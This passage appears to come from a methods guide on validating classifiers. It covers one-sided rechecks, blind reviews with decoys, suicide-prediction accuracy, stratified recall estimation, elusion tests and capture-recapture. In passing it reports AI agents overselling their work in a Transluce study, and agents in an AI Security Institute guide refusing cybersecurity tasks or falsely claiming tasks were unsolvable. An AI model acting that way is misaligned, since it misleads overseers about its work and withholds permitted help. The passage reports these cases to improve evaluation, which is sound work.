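Rechecking items on which a reader and a classifier disagree can go wrong, as Wang and Sang (2026) describe in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. They studied language models that can ask other software to run a code-testing tool. The software sometimes fails to recognise a request, and the model then appears not to have made one. To count these lost requests, the researchers used a strict text pattern as a classifier and checked it by hand.

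The sample contained 98 outputs, 40 of which the classifier had flagged. Of the 58 it had not flagged, 28 looked quite similar to the flagged ones because they matched a looser pattern. An annotator read all 98 without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

| | Annotator found a request | Annotator found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| Total | 29 | 69 | 98 |

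The classifier and the annotator agreed on 85 of the 98 outputs (kappa 0.713), and the annotator confirmed 28 of the 40 outputs the classifier had flagged, a precision of 70%. The researchers then went back to the 13 disagreements and showed the annotator only the passage that had matched the pattern. The annotator changed ten judgements, all to agree with the classifier, which raised kappa to 0.936 and precision to 95%.

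There were good reasons to look again, and many of the reversals were probably correct. In 11 of the 12 apparent false alarms, the request came after a block of code, and the annotator had taken the code for a direct answer and stopped reading. In the twelfth, the annotator couldn't see the request because the file they were given cut off every output after 2,400 characters.

The rise in kappa still isn't evidence that the labels are reliable. With yes-or-no labels, whenever the annotator changes a label that disagreed with the classifier's, the two then agree, and nobody rechecked the 85 outputs on which they already agreed. If the annotator had reversed six of the 12 apparent false alarms at random, kappa would have risen to 0.85. Wang and Sang reached the same conclusion when they audited their own procedure, calling the increase "a property of which items were re-examined, not evidence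 of reliability".

They then repeated the check with a second annotator, who read the same outputs in full and in a different order, without seeing any earlier labels. The two annotators and the classifier agreed on 83 outputs. Under a rule the researchers had set in advance, the other 15 went to a third person, who also saw no labels. That person decided six of the 15 against the classifier, compared with none in the first round. The final precision estimate was 90%.

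That is only two fewer than the 38 of 40 flagged outputs (95%) from the one-sided check, and its Wilson interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The flawed procedure gave a figure close to the better one here, but it could easily have been further off, and the researchers couldn't tell until they repeated the work.

The same mistake can distort a review of top-scored messages even if every correction is right. Suppose 80 of the top 100 messages are real cases. The reviewer wrongly rejects eight real cases and wrongly accepts eight false alarms, so she counts 80, which happens to be correct. A colleague then rereads only the 20 messages she rejected and restores the eight real cases. The count rises to 88 because it still includes the eight false alarms she accepted. An equally accurate rereading of all 100 messages would have kept the count at 80.

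### A blind review with decoys

A blind review tries to prevent these problems before anyone starts reading. For the top 100 messages, it could work as follows.

1. The team writes down what counts as suicidal before anyone opens a message. The definition covers likely borderline cases, such as a past attempt or a worried friend, and readers can answer "can't tell".
2. Someone who won't be a reader collects the top 100 messages and adds 100 decoys from lower in the ranking. Random messages make poor decoys because most are about lunch or homework, and a reader will recognise them at once. It is better to take many of them from the middle of the ranking, or from low-scored messages that mention death.
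3. The same person removes the scores, ranks and any highlighted words, shuffles all 200 messages and keeps the key. Every message comes with the same amount of surrounding conversation, and both readers see exactly the same text.
4. Two people read the messages separately. They know that the set contains decoys but not how many. The form asks for a short reason whether the answer is yes or no.
5. A third person, who can't see the earlier answers, rereads all the disagreements together with a random sample of the agreements, including messages that both readers accepted and messages that both rejected.
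6. The team opens the key only after all the judgements are final. It calculates precision from the top 100 alone, since the number of decoys was its own choice.

The decoys make it harder for readers to assume that the right answer is yes, and they help show when a reader is too lenient. If someone accepts 95 of the top 100 messages but also 40 of the decoys, the team should look at those 40 before it trusts the 95. A more even mix of positives and negatives also makes kappa easier to interpret. The BERT experiment used random sentences in much the same way.

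Rereading some of the messages on which both readers agree gives a rough estimate of how many they both got wrong. Suppose they agree on 180 of the 200 messages, and the third person rereads 40 of these and finds two errors. That suggests about nine errors among the 180, with a Wilson interval of about three to 30. If nine errors would change the team's decision, the third person should reread the rest.

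This procedure takes much longer than an ordinary review, in which one person reads 100 messages and makes 100 judgements. The two readers together make 400, and the third person makes another 60 if there are 20 disagreements and 40 sampled agreements. At 100 messages an hour, the review grows from one hour to almost five, not counting the time needed to write the definition and prepare the set. With suicidal messages, more people also read distressing material.

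Hiding the classifier's output may also slow readers down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a language model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts evoke. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they decided to keep the labels visible. But a small change in agreement can't rule out that seeing the labels drew both annotators toward the model's answers. The time saving may also be specific to a task with 24 labels per text, where correcting a completed form is quicker than filling in an empty one. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggested labels (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. For a single yes-or-no question, hiding the score probably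 adds little time.

A team that can't carry out the full procedure should at least write the definition first, hide the scores and shuffle the messages. These steps take the least work, and one reader can do them all. If there is time for a second reading, it should cover a random selection of accepted and rejected messages instead of only the rejected ones.

Some biases remain even in the full version. The highest-scored messages are often so explicit that readers can guess which ones they are. Two readers with the same training may make the same mistakes, and both will apply a bad definition as written. The review is still mostly a positive test, because 100 decoys are far too few to find missed cases that might occur once in 10,000 messages.

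Replacing the second reader with a language model would save money, but its errors may be correlated with the classifier's. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those from Llama, another language model, the average F1 was 0.62. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a review by one could easily miss the other's mistakes.

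## When a reviewer's judgement is not the truth

A blind review with decoys shows what careful readers think of the messages. Whether their judgement can count as the truth depends on what the classifier is supposed to find. For example, a classifier that flags the message "I'm going to end it tonight" could be meant to find any of three things.

| Target | What it means for this message | What would settle it |
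|---|---|---|
| Visible content | The message states an intention to die | A careful reading with a clear definition |
| Hidden state | The writer really intends to die | Nothing completely, though talking to the writer would help |
| Future outcome | The writer attempts suicide within a month | Finding out a month later |

A reviewer can judge a message's visible content by reading it, except in borderline cases. Reading also gives her some evidence of the hidden state, because people who intend to die are more likely to write such a message than people who don't, though someone who is joking can use the same words. She can't determine the future outcome, because the attempt hasn't happened when she reads the message and may never happen. If she confirms 95 of the top 100 messages, the classifier's precision on those messages is 95% for visible content, but it could be far lower for the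 hidden state and the future outcome.

Researchers can easily substitute one target for another. *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* describes a classifier that separates suicide notes from other texts. The researchers had few notes by people who had died by suicide, so they added online posts expressing suicidal thoughts, without knowing whether any of the writers had died. They merged the two collections because most of the linguistic features they measured were similar. But those features describe only the visible content of the texts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise suicidal language in general.

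### How well professionals can judge intent

Suicide notes allow an unusual test of whether readers can detect a hidden state. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2008) gave five mental health professionals 66 notes, some by people who had died by suicide and some simulated. The professionals classified 71% correctly.

A later test by Pestian and others used 33 genuine suicide notes and 33 that healthy volunteers had written on request. Eleven professionals told the two kinds apart correctly 63% of the time and 31 psychiatric trainees 49%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of nine machine learning algorithms reached 78%, though picking the best of nine on so few notes overstates its accuracy.

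Both kinds of note were supposed to look like suicide notes, so the readers couldn't tell them apart by topic. False alarms in practice are often easier to spot, because a song lyric or a homework question is usually recognizable. But when a false alarm closely resembles a real case, even a professional's reading is only weak evidence of what the writer intends.

### A photograph without its context

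Sometimes the missing information exists, but the reviewer doesn't have it. In the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, Hill (2022) describes a San Francisco father she calls Mark. In February 2021 he photographed his son's swollen penis to track the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures for a video appointment. Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for child sexual abuse material flagged them. Google disabled his account, and the police opened an investigation.

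Hill's follow-up article, which the blog Pixel Envy quotes, reports that human moderators at Google also looked at the photos and judged that they broke the company's rules. The moderators saw explicit close-ups of a child's genitals, with Mark's hand visible in one. The photos did not show the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions. Its head of child safety operations told Hill that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness, but the symptom Mark described was swelling.

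Google's reviewers then searched the account and found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember it but thought it was probably a private family moment. The police, who had everything Google had on him, concluded that no crime had occurred. In a similar case in Houston, a detective quickly cleared the father after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google stood by both decisions.

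Hill saw Mark's photos and called the decision to flag them understandable. The classifier and the moderators were right if the target was explicit images of a child's genitals, but wrong if it was abuse, because that depends on why the father took the photos. Two more reviewers shown the same photos would probably have confirmed the flag, and a precision figure based on their verdicts would have counted a sick child's medical photos as true positives.

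Correcting these errors takes more information rather than more readers. In December 2022 Google began letting people provide more context when they appeal, according to *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Neither father got his account back. Google filed over 600,000 reports of abuse material in 2021 alone, so we can't tell from two cases how common such errors are.

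Reviews of AI systems can have the same limitation. In the Transluce study, for example, transcripts alone did not always show how severe an agent's overselling was.

### What happens after the flag

A reviewer may correctly identify suicidal thoughts, but most people who express them won't die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. In the studies that followed people over time, 1.7% of those who had expressed such thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years. The figure was 3.9% for psychiatric patients and 0.3% for other people. About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment.

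These figures come mostly from clinical assessments, not messages, and they vary widely between studies. Explicit messages may also indicate a higher risk, since suicide plans were more strongly associated with later suicide than suicidal thoughts in general were. Still, a classifier could have a precision of 100% for suicidal thoughts and only a few per cent for later suicide.

Other models try to predict the outcome directly, usually from medical records. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. They counted only suicide and hospital-treated self-harm as outcomes. In the table, specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag. Cohort studies follow a whole group. Case-control studies select people with and without the outcome,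 often in equal numbers, which tends to overstate accuracy.

| Outcome and type of study | AUROC | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The precision figures use base rates from the cohort studies. For suicide, the base rate was 0.7% a year, so about 70 of 10,000 patients would die by suicide in a year. A model with the pooled recall and specificity would flag about 528 patients, including 32 of those 70, and would class the other 38 as low risk.

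In the cohort studies, the models classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. That share depends partly on the threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags roughly the top 5% of scores. The underlying studies were also weak, with only three of the 53 at low risk of bias.

As with the messages, precision depends heavily on the base rate. If recall is ten times the false-alarm rate, which is about the best of the pooled figures, precision for suicide in the general population is 0.1%, because the base rate is only 0.01% a year. Precision rises to 66% for repeated self-harm among people just treated for self-harm in hospital, where the base rate is 16%.

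Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommend assessing every self-harm patient's needs instead. A cheap intervention might not need high precision, and they cite a simulation in which following up flagged patients could be cost-effective with a recall of only 17%, if specificity was 95%. But they argue that many of the people such a test misses could also have benefited.

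More recent results look similar. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026), 20% of the young patients with depression whom the model placed in the top tenth for risk attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest. Although the difference is large, four-fifths of the flagged patients made no attempt, and the figures imply that about 60% of the attempts were by patients the model had not flagged.

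### Why high-risk records look convincing

A clinician who reads the medical records that a suicide prediction model scored highest will probably find them alarming. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) lists the risk factors in 102 models. Previous attempts or self-harm appeared in 68 models, depression in 50, alcohol or drug use in 34 and suicidal thoughts in 31. Clinicians look for these same factors, so they would often agree with a model even if neither could predict who will attempt suicide.

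A patient's record can also make a suicide attempt easy to imagine without showing how many people with similar records never make one. In *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested a model on 118,095 patients of a hospital system in Massachusetts. Patients in its "very high" risk group were about 60 times as likely as the average patient to have a recorded attempt in the following year, but only 10% of them had one. Of the 203 patients with a recorded attempt, 119 had been in the "low" risk group, which was by far the largest.

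A clinician who reads a "very high" risk record is right to think "this person is in much more danger than most", but if she thinks "this person will probably attempt suicide", she is wrong about nine times out of ten. A review form that records only whether the flag "looks correct" doesn't distinguish between these judgements.

In psychology, a measure has face validity if it appears to measure the right thing. Reading a classifier's highest-scored items mainly tests face validity. Showing that the classifier measures the intended concept requires evidence other than the reader's impression of those items. For suicidal intent, a clinician could interview the writers without knowing their scores, and researchers could check whether people who disclose intent had scored higher than people who are grieving or who write dark fiction. They could also check whether scores fall when people recover.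 The classifier could fail either check even if its top 100 messages all seemed to express suicidal intent.

Poor face validity is a good reason to investigate a classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is bad. In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, Tran, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 7,399 patients for 180 days after a suicide risk assessment. A model that used the patients' medical records predicted suicide risk better than the clinicians, who had used an 18-point checklist. A clinician who thinks such a model has scored a patient too high may therefore be mistaken.

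### False positives as "true alarms"

Some researchers argue that the usual way of counting errors is unfair to suicide classification models, because a person who hasn't attempted suicide may still be in danger. In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) tested this with a survey of Norwegian adolescents. In 1992, 10,832 of them answered the question "Have you ever tried to take your own life", and 8.4% said yes. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the adolescents to identify those who had said yes from their other answers, on topics such as depression, loneliness, school and family. On the remaining 30%, the model had an AUROC of 0.886.

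The false positives were adolescents whom the model flagged although they had reported no suicide attempt. The researchers then checked who reported one in a second survey, from 1994. With the threshold set for a specificity of 60%, the false positives were 2.96 times as likely to do so as the true negatives, and at a specificity of 97.5% they were 7.22 times as likely. At higher thresholds, the false positives were also more similar to the true positives in depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The researchers therefore describe false positives as "true alarms" who belong in prevention programmes.

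This is good evidence that the model's errors were not random. But a high relative risk can mean that most flagged people never make an attempt, and the paper doesn't give the absolute risk. In the whole second survey, 156 adolescents reported a first attempt, apparently out of about 7,400 who answered the question. If so, the false positives' risk at the strictest threshold was roughly 13%.

The estimate at that threshold is also imprecise, since the model flagged only about 75 adolescents without a reported attempt, and some of them probably didn't answer the second survey. The lower end of the confidence interval was 3.06. Another problem is that both surveys asked whether the person had *ever* made an attempt. An adolescent who hid an earlier attempt in 1992 and admitted it in 1994 would look like a new case, when the model had in fact flagged a real attempt that the reference label missed.

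If false positives get credit for later attempts, the model should also lose credit for the later attempts it missed. Let *f* be the share of adolescents without a reported attempt whom the model flagged, and *R* their relative risk. Assuming that flagged and unflagged adolescents were equally likely to answer the second survey, the share of new attempts that came from the flagged group is

*fR* / (*fR* + 1 − *f*).

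At the strictest threshold, *f* is 0.025 and *R* is 7.22, so 16% of new attempts came from adolescents the model had flagged. At the most lenient threshold, this share rises to 66%, but the model then flags 40% of the adolescents who had reported no attempt.

Haghish and colleagues' claim could be refuted because they named an outcome, a period and a comparison group, and the relative risk could have turned out to be 1. The argument cannot be refuted when someone applies it to individual cases without such a test. The classifier then counts as right whether or not a flagged person attempts suicide, because a person who doesn't can still be called "at risk". A defender of a deception detector could similarly claim that every honest response it flags reflects a hidden inclination to lie.

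To avoid this, a team should state before the follow-up what rate of attempts it expects among flagged people and over what period. It should also choose a demanding comparison, such as flagged adolescents against equally depressed ones whom the model did not flag, because almost any score that rises with depression would separate the Norwegian false positives from the true negatives.

### When the reference label is wrong

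Follow-up data and expert labels can contain errors too, so a disagreement with them isn't always the classifier's mistake. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) built a model that sorts documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial or safe. To check the benchmark's labels, two reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing those labels or the model's answers, and agreed with each other on 197.

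The model and the benchmark disagreed on 25 of the 200 documents. Both reviewers judged 15 of these (60%) to be labelling errors in the benchmark and left the other ten as errors by the model. Treating the benchmark as the truth would have counted all 25 as model errors, an error rate of 12.5% across the 200 documents.

However, the second review covered only 18 disputed cases, chosen because the benchmark's label might be wrong. Like the one-sided recheck in Wang and Sang's study, it could raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it. Dobrovolskyi also reports a final accuracy of 90.8% on 195 documents, after excluding five ambiguous ones. That implies about 18 errors instead of ten, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the blind relabelling also revealed documents on which the model and the benchmark were both wrong. Dobrovolskyi developed both the model and the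 benchmark, so an outside check would be valuable.

Some disagreements may not have a correct answer. In a separate test on 100 medical transcriptions, the model labelled 18 as personal information, often citing the American law on the privacy of health records. A patient's record is both medical and personal, but the benchmark allows only one main category, so these disagreements are more about how the categories are defined than about what the documents contain.

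Suicide research has similar problems, because researchers often identify attempts by diagnosis codes in medical records. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, which tested a model in five American health systems, clinicians reviewed records and found the codes had a precision above 70%. If 30% of the coded attempts weren't attempts, a model that predicted every real attempt and nothing else would appear to have a recall of 70%.

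Faulty labels can also make a model look better than it is. In *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024) warn that a code researchers count as a new attempt may refer to an old one. Suppose a patient attempts suicide in March and a doctor enters the code again at a check-up in June. A model that uses the March attempt to predict the June code will seem to have predicted a second attempt that never happened.

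## What samples from the rest of the scores add

Reading the top of the ranking can't show how many suicidal messages the classifier missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no statistical method can determine the number missed from the top of the ranking alone.

The flagged messages would be the same whether none of the unflagged messages were suicidal or all of them were, so a method that uses only the flagged messages has to give the same answer in both cases. Any valid upper limit it gives on missed cases therefore has to include every unflagged message. Nobody would believe that every unflagged message on a real service is suicidal, but the reason for disbelieving it comes from outside the review.

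### Sampling by score band

The remedy is to read some messages from every part of the ranking. The reviewer divides the ranking into score bands, with one border at the threshold, and draws a random sample from each band. She should fix the borders and sample sizes before she starts, then shuffle the samples together and read them blind. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the estimator for document searches, and it works the same way here:

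total positives = sum over bands of (band size × share of the band's sample that is positive)

recall = estimated positives in the flagged bands / total positives.

Suppose the service flags the top 2,000 of its million messages, and the reviewer reads 1,800 messages from three bands.

| Band | Messages | Read | Suicidal | Estimated suicidal messages in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (flagged) | 2,000 | 200 | 90 | 900 |
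| Middle | 48,000 | 600 | 3 | 240 |
| Bottom | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 93 | 1,140 |

Estimated recall is 900 / 1,140, or 79%.

She read one in ten of the flagged messages but only one in 80 of those in the middle band, so each suicidal message she found in the middle band has to count eight times as much as a flagged one. Without this weighting, recall would wrongly come out as 97%, because 90 of the 93 suicidal messages she found were flagged.

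A random sample of 1,800 messages drawn without score bands would contain about two suicidal messages on average, far too few to estimate recall.

Still, the recall estimate of 79% is fragile. If one of the 1,000 messages sampled from the bottom band had been suicidal, the estimated total would have risen by 950 and estimated recall would have dropped to 43%. Finding none doesn't rule out 950 suicidal messages in that band, because a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them 37% of the time.

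### The rule of three

The rule of three gives an upper limit when a sample contains no positives. If a share *p* of a band is positive, the chance that *n* random messages include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5% is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With *n* = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. That sounds tiny, but 0.3% of 950,000 is 2,850 suicidal messages. If the bottom band contained that many and the other two estimates were right, recall would be 900 / 3,990, or about 23%.

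The reviewer has to read much more of the bottom band to lower the limit. The next table covers the case where she continues to find nothing.

| Messages read in the bottom band | Upper limit on suicidal messages there | Recall at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 570 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 285 | 63% |
| 28,500 | 100 | 73% |

Reading 28,500 messages at 100 an hour would take 285 hours, and a better way of choosing messages wouldn't help enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of readings has to grow in proportion to the size of the unread pool divided by the number of misses one wants to rule out. Suppose a reviewer wants a procedure that wrongly rules out 100 or more misses at most 5% of the time, and correctly rules them out at least 95% of the time when there are no misses. The reviewer then has to read at least 8,550 messages from the bottom band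 on average, even when using the earlier messages to choose each new one.

The figure of 2,850 is a limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The reviewer should likewise report an estimated recall of 79% and give 23% only as a figure her sample can't rule out.

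Recall could be even lower than 23%, because that figure holds the other two estimates fixed. The Wilson intervals are about 770 to 1,040 suicidal messages for the top band and 80 to 700 for the middle one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower limit for the flagged part with an upper limit for the rest, dividing the permitted 5% error between the two limits. Extending this to three bands with equal shares of the error gives a lower limit on recall of about 14%.

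These calculations also assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful events when a trial found none. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of suicidal messages, the limit of 2,850 rises to about 3,560. A false positive distorts the estimate more, since mistaking one song lyric in the bottom band for a real case adds 950 nonexistent cases. A second person should therefore reread every positive from the lower bands and some of the negatives.

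Small samples tend to overestimate a classifier's recall even when the assessors make no mistakes. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't retrieve. True recall is 25%. If assessors sample 100 documents from each group, their estimates average 31%, and about one time in 20 they find no relevant documents in the unretrieved group and estimate recall at 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

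### Near the threshold and far below it

Researchers who search records of AI systems' behaviour face the same problem. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues recommend checking an automated scanner on a sample that covers all of its categories and levels of uncertainty, including cases near the threshold. If the scanner reports only what it detects, they also recommend reading a sample of the non-detections.

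Reading cases near the threshold helps in deciding where the threshold should be and in finding gaps in the definition. Suppose 12 of the 100 messages just below rank 2,000 are suicidal. Flagging those 100 would find 12 more real cases and raise 88 false alarms, and the service can decide whether that is worthwhile. But messages near the threshold are a poor guide to the hundreds of thousands much further down, where the classifier may have missed a whole kind of suicidal message.

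Dubois and colleagues' own example shows why non-detections matter. To find cases where AI agents had refused to work on cybersecurity tasks, they first searched transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". When they read transcripts by hand, they found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword, so they replaced the search with a language model. In a later check, they found agents that gave up while claiming that the task was unsolvable, and they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include these. They would have missed both problems if they had read only the transcripts that matched the keywords.

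For rare behaviour, the guide suggests running a broader scanner first and reading what it flags. The reviewer could search the bottom band for messages that mention death, pills or goodbyes, and treat the matches as a separate band. This is likely to find missed cases much faster than reading messages at random. It can't put a limit on how many cases were missed among the messages that don't match, so those still need their own sample.

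Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question. If the aim is to limit the number of missed cases, the rule of three gives a good first answer, though it often requires reviewing a large sample.

### A recall of 91% based on 35 unflagged items

Security teams use detection rules to raise alerts about suspicious computer activity. When a rule causes too many false alarms, someone adds an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, wrote an automatic test to find added exclusions in nine years of revisions to a public collection of rules. The test flagged 1,642 of 8,234 revisions.

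To check the test, one of the authors labelled 120 revisions by hand. He confirmed 48 of the 58 flagged revisions he could decide, a precision of 83% (Wilson interval 71% to 90%). At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 flagged revisions would be real cases. The unflagged revisions fell into four groups, or strata, which play the same role as score bands. The counts below are from the paper, and the intervals are Wilson intervals for them.

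| Test's verdict on the revision | Revisions | Decided by hand | Missed cases found | Interval for the share missed | Implied missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exclusion, but the rule also covers more | 73 | 5 | 1 | 4–62% | 3–46 |
| Rewrite with no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 12–65% | 43–229 |
| Exclusion removed | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0–32% | 0–99 |
| No change to exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0–23% | 0–1,337 |

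The point estimates are 15 missed cases in the first stratum, 118 in the second and none in the other two. Recall is therefore 1,359 / (1,359 + 133), or 91%, as the paper reports. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give no single interval for this figure because it would suggest more precision than their design supports.

The intervals for each stratum show where the uncertainty is. The largest stratum contains 71% of the revisions, but its estimate of zero is based on only 13 decided items. If the true value were at the upper end of that stratum's interval and the other estimates stayed the same, recall would be about 48%.

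We have good reason to expect far fewer misses than that, because the test found no change to the exclusions in this stratum. But that reason comes from how the test works, not from the 13 items. Users of a suicide classifier have much less reason for confidence, because nobody can tell from its design which messages it is bound to catch. The author also couldn't decide on 27 of the 120 revisions and left them out, so the estimates apply only to revisions clear enough to judge.

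### Elusion tests in legal discovery

Lawyers have sampled discarded items for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and it often uses a classifier to decide which ones people will read. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant:

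elusion = missed cases / (missed cases + true negatives).

An elusion test samples the discarded documents to estimate what share of them are relevant. In a common version, called accept on zero, the review ends only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

Elusion can be low even when recall is low. In the worked example, estimated elusion is 240 / 998,000, or 0.024%. A classifier that flagged nothing on the same data would have an elusion of only 0.114% and a recall of zero. Almost any elusion figure looks reassuring when the target is rare, so a team should always convert it into a number of missed cases and compare that with the number found.

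According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), there is an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents because that many is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. But two per cent of the 998,000 unflagged messages is about 20,000, many times the number of suicidal messages in the whole collection. The margin is narrower when the share of suicidal messages is near zero, but a sample of 2,399 with none would still be compatible with about 1,250 missed messages and a recall of 42%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for quoting such margins as if they also applied to recall.

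Repeating the test until the classifier passes makes a wrong pass more likely. Lewis and colleagues describe teams that draw a sample, use the relevant documents they find in it to train the classifier further, and then draw another sample. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing and the classifier doesn't improve, the chance that at least one of ten tests passes is about 40%. Retraining may well improve the classifier, but the final result will still tend to be too optimistic, because the team is more likely to stop on a sample that happens to be favorable.

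A reviewer who finds three missed cases in the middle band and adds them to the training data also needs a fresh sample to measure the new classifier. If she wants to choose among ten thresholds, she can name all ten in advance and split the 5% error equally among them. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, she then needs about 1.8 times as many readings per threshold.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that low recall matters less in legal discovery than it seems. It calculates that even at 50% recall, the missed documents contain a new topic less than 5% of the time. The argument is sensible when documents repeat one another and a lawyer needs each fact only once. It doesn't apply to suicidal messages, where a missed message may come from another person in danger. Even in a lawsuit, a classifier can miss a topic completely without overall recall showing it.

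### Positives from other sources

Reading random messages is a slow way to find missed cases, so teams often collect positives another way and check how many the classifier flagged.

Checking a classifier's recall takes few positives if they are a random sample of all the real cases. Lewis and colleagues calculated how many such positives a legal review has to find before it can stop, and the same arithmetic works for a classifier. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, a team needs the classifier to flag all of 14 known positives, 28 of 30, 45 of 50 or 135 of 158. Getting a random sample is the hard part. If one message in 1,000 is suicidal, a team has to read about 14,000 randomly chosen messages to find 14 positives. Easier sources don't provide random samples, and each has its own bias.

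Planted cases are messages that someone writes for the test and sends through the system. They check the whole process, including whether the classifier is running at all. A few planted requests a week would probably have exposed the setting that kept Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off its contractor platforms for almost a year. But planted cases cover only the kinds of messages their writers think of. If clinicians write 100 explicit disclosures and the classifier flags 98, its recall on less explicit ones could still be poor. The writers should work from the definition and from real cases found elsewhere, not from the classifier's top-scored messages.

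User reports come from real life, so they can include kinds of message that no test writer would think of. But people report what they notice and what alarms them. A friend is more likely to report "I have the pills in front of me" than "you can have my guitar", and other people might never see a private message to a chatbot.

A second detector can check all the messages, and the most useful ones to read are those that it flags and the first detector doesn't. Dubois and colleagues recommend running different methods, such as a language model and a keyword search, and reading the cases where they disagree. The detectors should differ as much as possible in their training data and design, because two language models can easily make the same mistakes, as GPT-4 and Llama appeared to do when they labelled interviews about vaccination.

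### Estimating what neither source found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two sources to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose a detector finds 200 suicidal messages, counting only those that a reader has confirmed. Users separately report 50 suicidal messages, 40 of which the detector also found. If the two sources are independent, the detector should have found the same share of all suicidal messages as of the reported ones, which is 40 / 50, or 80%. The estimated total is therefore

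200 × 50 / 40 = 250.

The two sources together found 210 messages, so about 40 remain unfound. With only 50 reports, the Wilson interval for recall is about 67% to 89%.

Researchers have adapted more advanced versions to document review. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses one to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, so that they can stop at a target recall. In simulations, the method worked well both with the estimate itself and with a more cautious rule based on its 95% confidence interval. The method required a new way of sampling documents, because the usual procedure of always reading the most promising ones next doesn't suit such estimators.

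The assumption that detectors and people find cases independently is weak. Both find blatant cases most easily, which makes the overlap between their findings too large. In the following example, only the first of the four totals would change, and the reviewer can't see that total.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Found by the detector | 152 | 48 | 200 |
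| Reported by users | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 38 | 2 | 40 |

She would again estimate 250 cases and a recall of 80%, but there are 400 cases and recall is 50%. Within each column the two sources are independent, since the detector finds 95% of blatant cases and 20% of subtle ones whether or not anyone reports them. Her estimates are wrong because 80% of the reports concern blatant cases, which make up only 40% of the total.

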